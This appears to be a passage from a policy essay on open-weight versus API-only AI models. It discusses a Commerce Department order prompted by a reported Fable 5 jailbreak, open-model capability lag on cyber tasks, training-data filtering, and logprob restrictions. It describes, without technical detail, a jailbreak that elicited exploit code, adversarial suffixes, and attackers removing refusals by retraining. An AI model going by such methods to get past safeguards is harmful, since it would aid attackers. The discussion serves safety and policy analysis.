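Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than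 five hours after the order arrived.

A jailbreak seems to have prompted the order, though the government gave a broader reason. Anthropic wrote that the letter did not detail the security concern, but that it understood officials to believe they knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this belief to a report by Amazon researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* gives a similar account, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration.

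*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, testified in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's involvement.

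These accounts are compatible, because a jailbreak would have given officials a reason to doubt that Fable 5's safeguards could keep a hostile military from using the underlying model's abilities. But the public evidence that a jailbreak prompted the order comes from Anthropic and press reports, not from the reasons Commerce officials gave.

The jailbreak was apparently modest, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that it used an adversarial suffix. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at the company's request and was not paid, agreed with it. In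 remarks that Willison collected, she described the behavior as ordinary defensive work.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Everyone who used Fable 5 after July 1 got the new safeguard, whether they wanted it or not. Moonshot or DeepSeek could publish a safer version of an open-weight model just as quickly, but an attacker would have no reason to install it.

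Recalling a model cannot undo what people have already done with it, and achieves little if they can get the same help elsewhere. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability that worried the department. For the behavior in the Amazon report, Anthropic's tests suggest that withdrawing one model made little difference, because other models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

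### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker has to weigh how easy a model is to jailbreak against how capable it is. The best open-weight models are easier to misuse than the best-protected API-only models, but less capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put this capability lag at less than a year.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of performance and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

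The UK AI Security Institute's newer comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes tests on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The open-weight Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the abilities available to everyone had grown.

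In June, only organizations that Anthropic trusted could use Mythos 5, but by November anyone with enough hardware could run a model that matched it on those ranges. FAR.AI had estimated that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000, but an attacker who wanted this level of help with hacking no longer had to spend that much.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for its model, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who mainly needed help with coding would therefore lose little by choosing Kimi. UK AISI's figures cover hacking and don't measure how far open-weight models trail in biology, where the possible harm may be greater.

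A lag of a few months helps if defenders use the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, and open-weight models are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people of the danger and prepare for it. The argument is about AI systems that might try to take control, and the essay considers human misuse the more troubling risk. A head start can also help against hackers, because a software company with early access to a strong model can find and fix its own vulnerabilities before attackers have anything comparable. Five months is much less useful against a biological threat if the defense is a vaccine that takes years to develop and distribute.

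### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can't apply filters, monitoring or bans to copies it doesn't host. It can still try to build protection into the model. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but further training can undo it. A model that never learned something dangerous should be harder to misuse, because an attacker would have to add the missing knowledge instead of just removing the refusals.

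O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by leaving dangerous biological material out of the training data. Their models resisted later retraining much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so this protection is weaker against someone who already has the right documents.

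Moonshot has applied a version of the idea to a leading model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
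| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. An attacker could also choose the DeepSeek model, which scored higher. UK AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5 after these cuts, so they did not stop Kimi from reaching the level the strongest closed models had reached in June.

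One reason may be that Moonshot intervened late. It made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving material out of that extra training could not erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before any training began. Another reason may be that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Someone who can find a flaw to repair it has most of the skill needed to exploit it. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the ability described in the Amazon report without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Facts about a particular pathogen are probably easier to leave out.

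Moonshot's scores also measure the model as released, not after an attacker has retrained it on hacking material. Some developers try to make this retraining difficult, but these defenses face the problem that Athalye and colleagues found with image classifiers. Their designers can test only the attacks they think of, while an attacker with the weights can try others unobserved for as long as they like.

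A developer can reasonably hope only to make retraining expensive. If restoring a dangerous ability cost nearly as much as training a new model, few criminals could afford it, but wealthy governments could. A single group that paid for it could then give the altered weights to everyone else.

### The case for open weights

Filters on API-only models can obstruct people trying to stop an attack. In an incident report that Willison quotes, a security team investigating a break-in first sent its logs to leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the logs, which were full of real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish the investigators from an attacker. The team switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and worked out what had happened. When the team wrote its report, it did not know whether the intruder had used a jailbroken commercial model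 or an open-weight one.

A provider can reduce this problem by giving approved defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a team in an emergency may not have time to apply, and a small company or a foreign hospital may not qualify.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's permission, and much of the evidence about suffixes comes from open-weight models such as Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma. UK AISI warns that open releases can't be recalled, but it counts safety research among their benefits.

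The permanence of an open-weight release also protects honest users. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 had done nothing wrong and had no warning. If a hospital or software company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, a dispute between the developer and a government can't cut off its access. The developer can't recall the weights, which creates a security problem but also guarantees that users can keep running the model.

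The risks remain despite these benefits, and how the two compare depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk argument implies that releasing weights does little harm to security if they add little to what people can already download. The decision is much harder for the developer whose open-weight model would be the first to reach a new level of biological or cyber ability, because developers can cite that release as a precedent for every later one.

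### What interface restrictions can still protect

When comparable open-weight models exist, a determined attacker can download one and remove its refusals. Hiding an API-only model's logprobs and limiting queries to it therefore cannot keep the attacker from getting the kind of help open-weight models give. These restrictions mainly protect capabilities that open-weight models lack.

Restrictions are therefore most valuable on a provider's strongest models. If a model is no better than one that anyone can download, withholding its logprobs inconveniences honest developers and barely hinders most attackers. OpenAI's current rules partly follow this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs while some cheaper models in the family probably do. Suffixes sometimes transfer between models, so a provider should still check whether those found using a cheaper model's logprobs work on its strongest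 model.

For the strongest models, restrictions make each attack slower and more visible, and give the provider time to train a new classifier or, in an extreme case, shut the model down. On cyber tasks, recent experience suggests that this protection lasts roughly four to seven months after a model's release. The provider can make its own model harder to jailbreak during those months, but it can't control when another company will publish the weights of an equally capable model.
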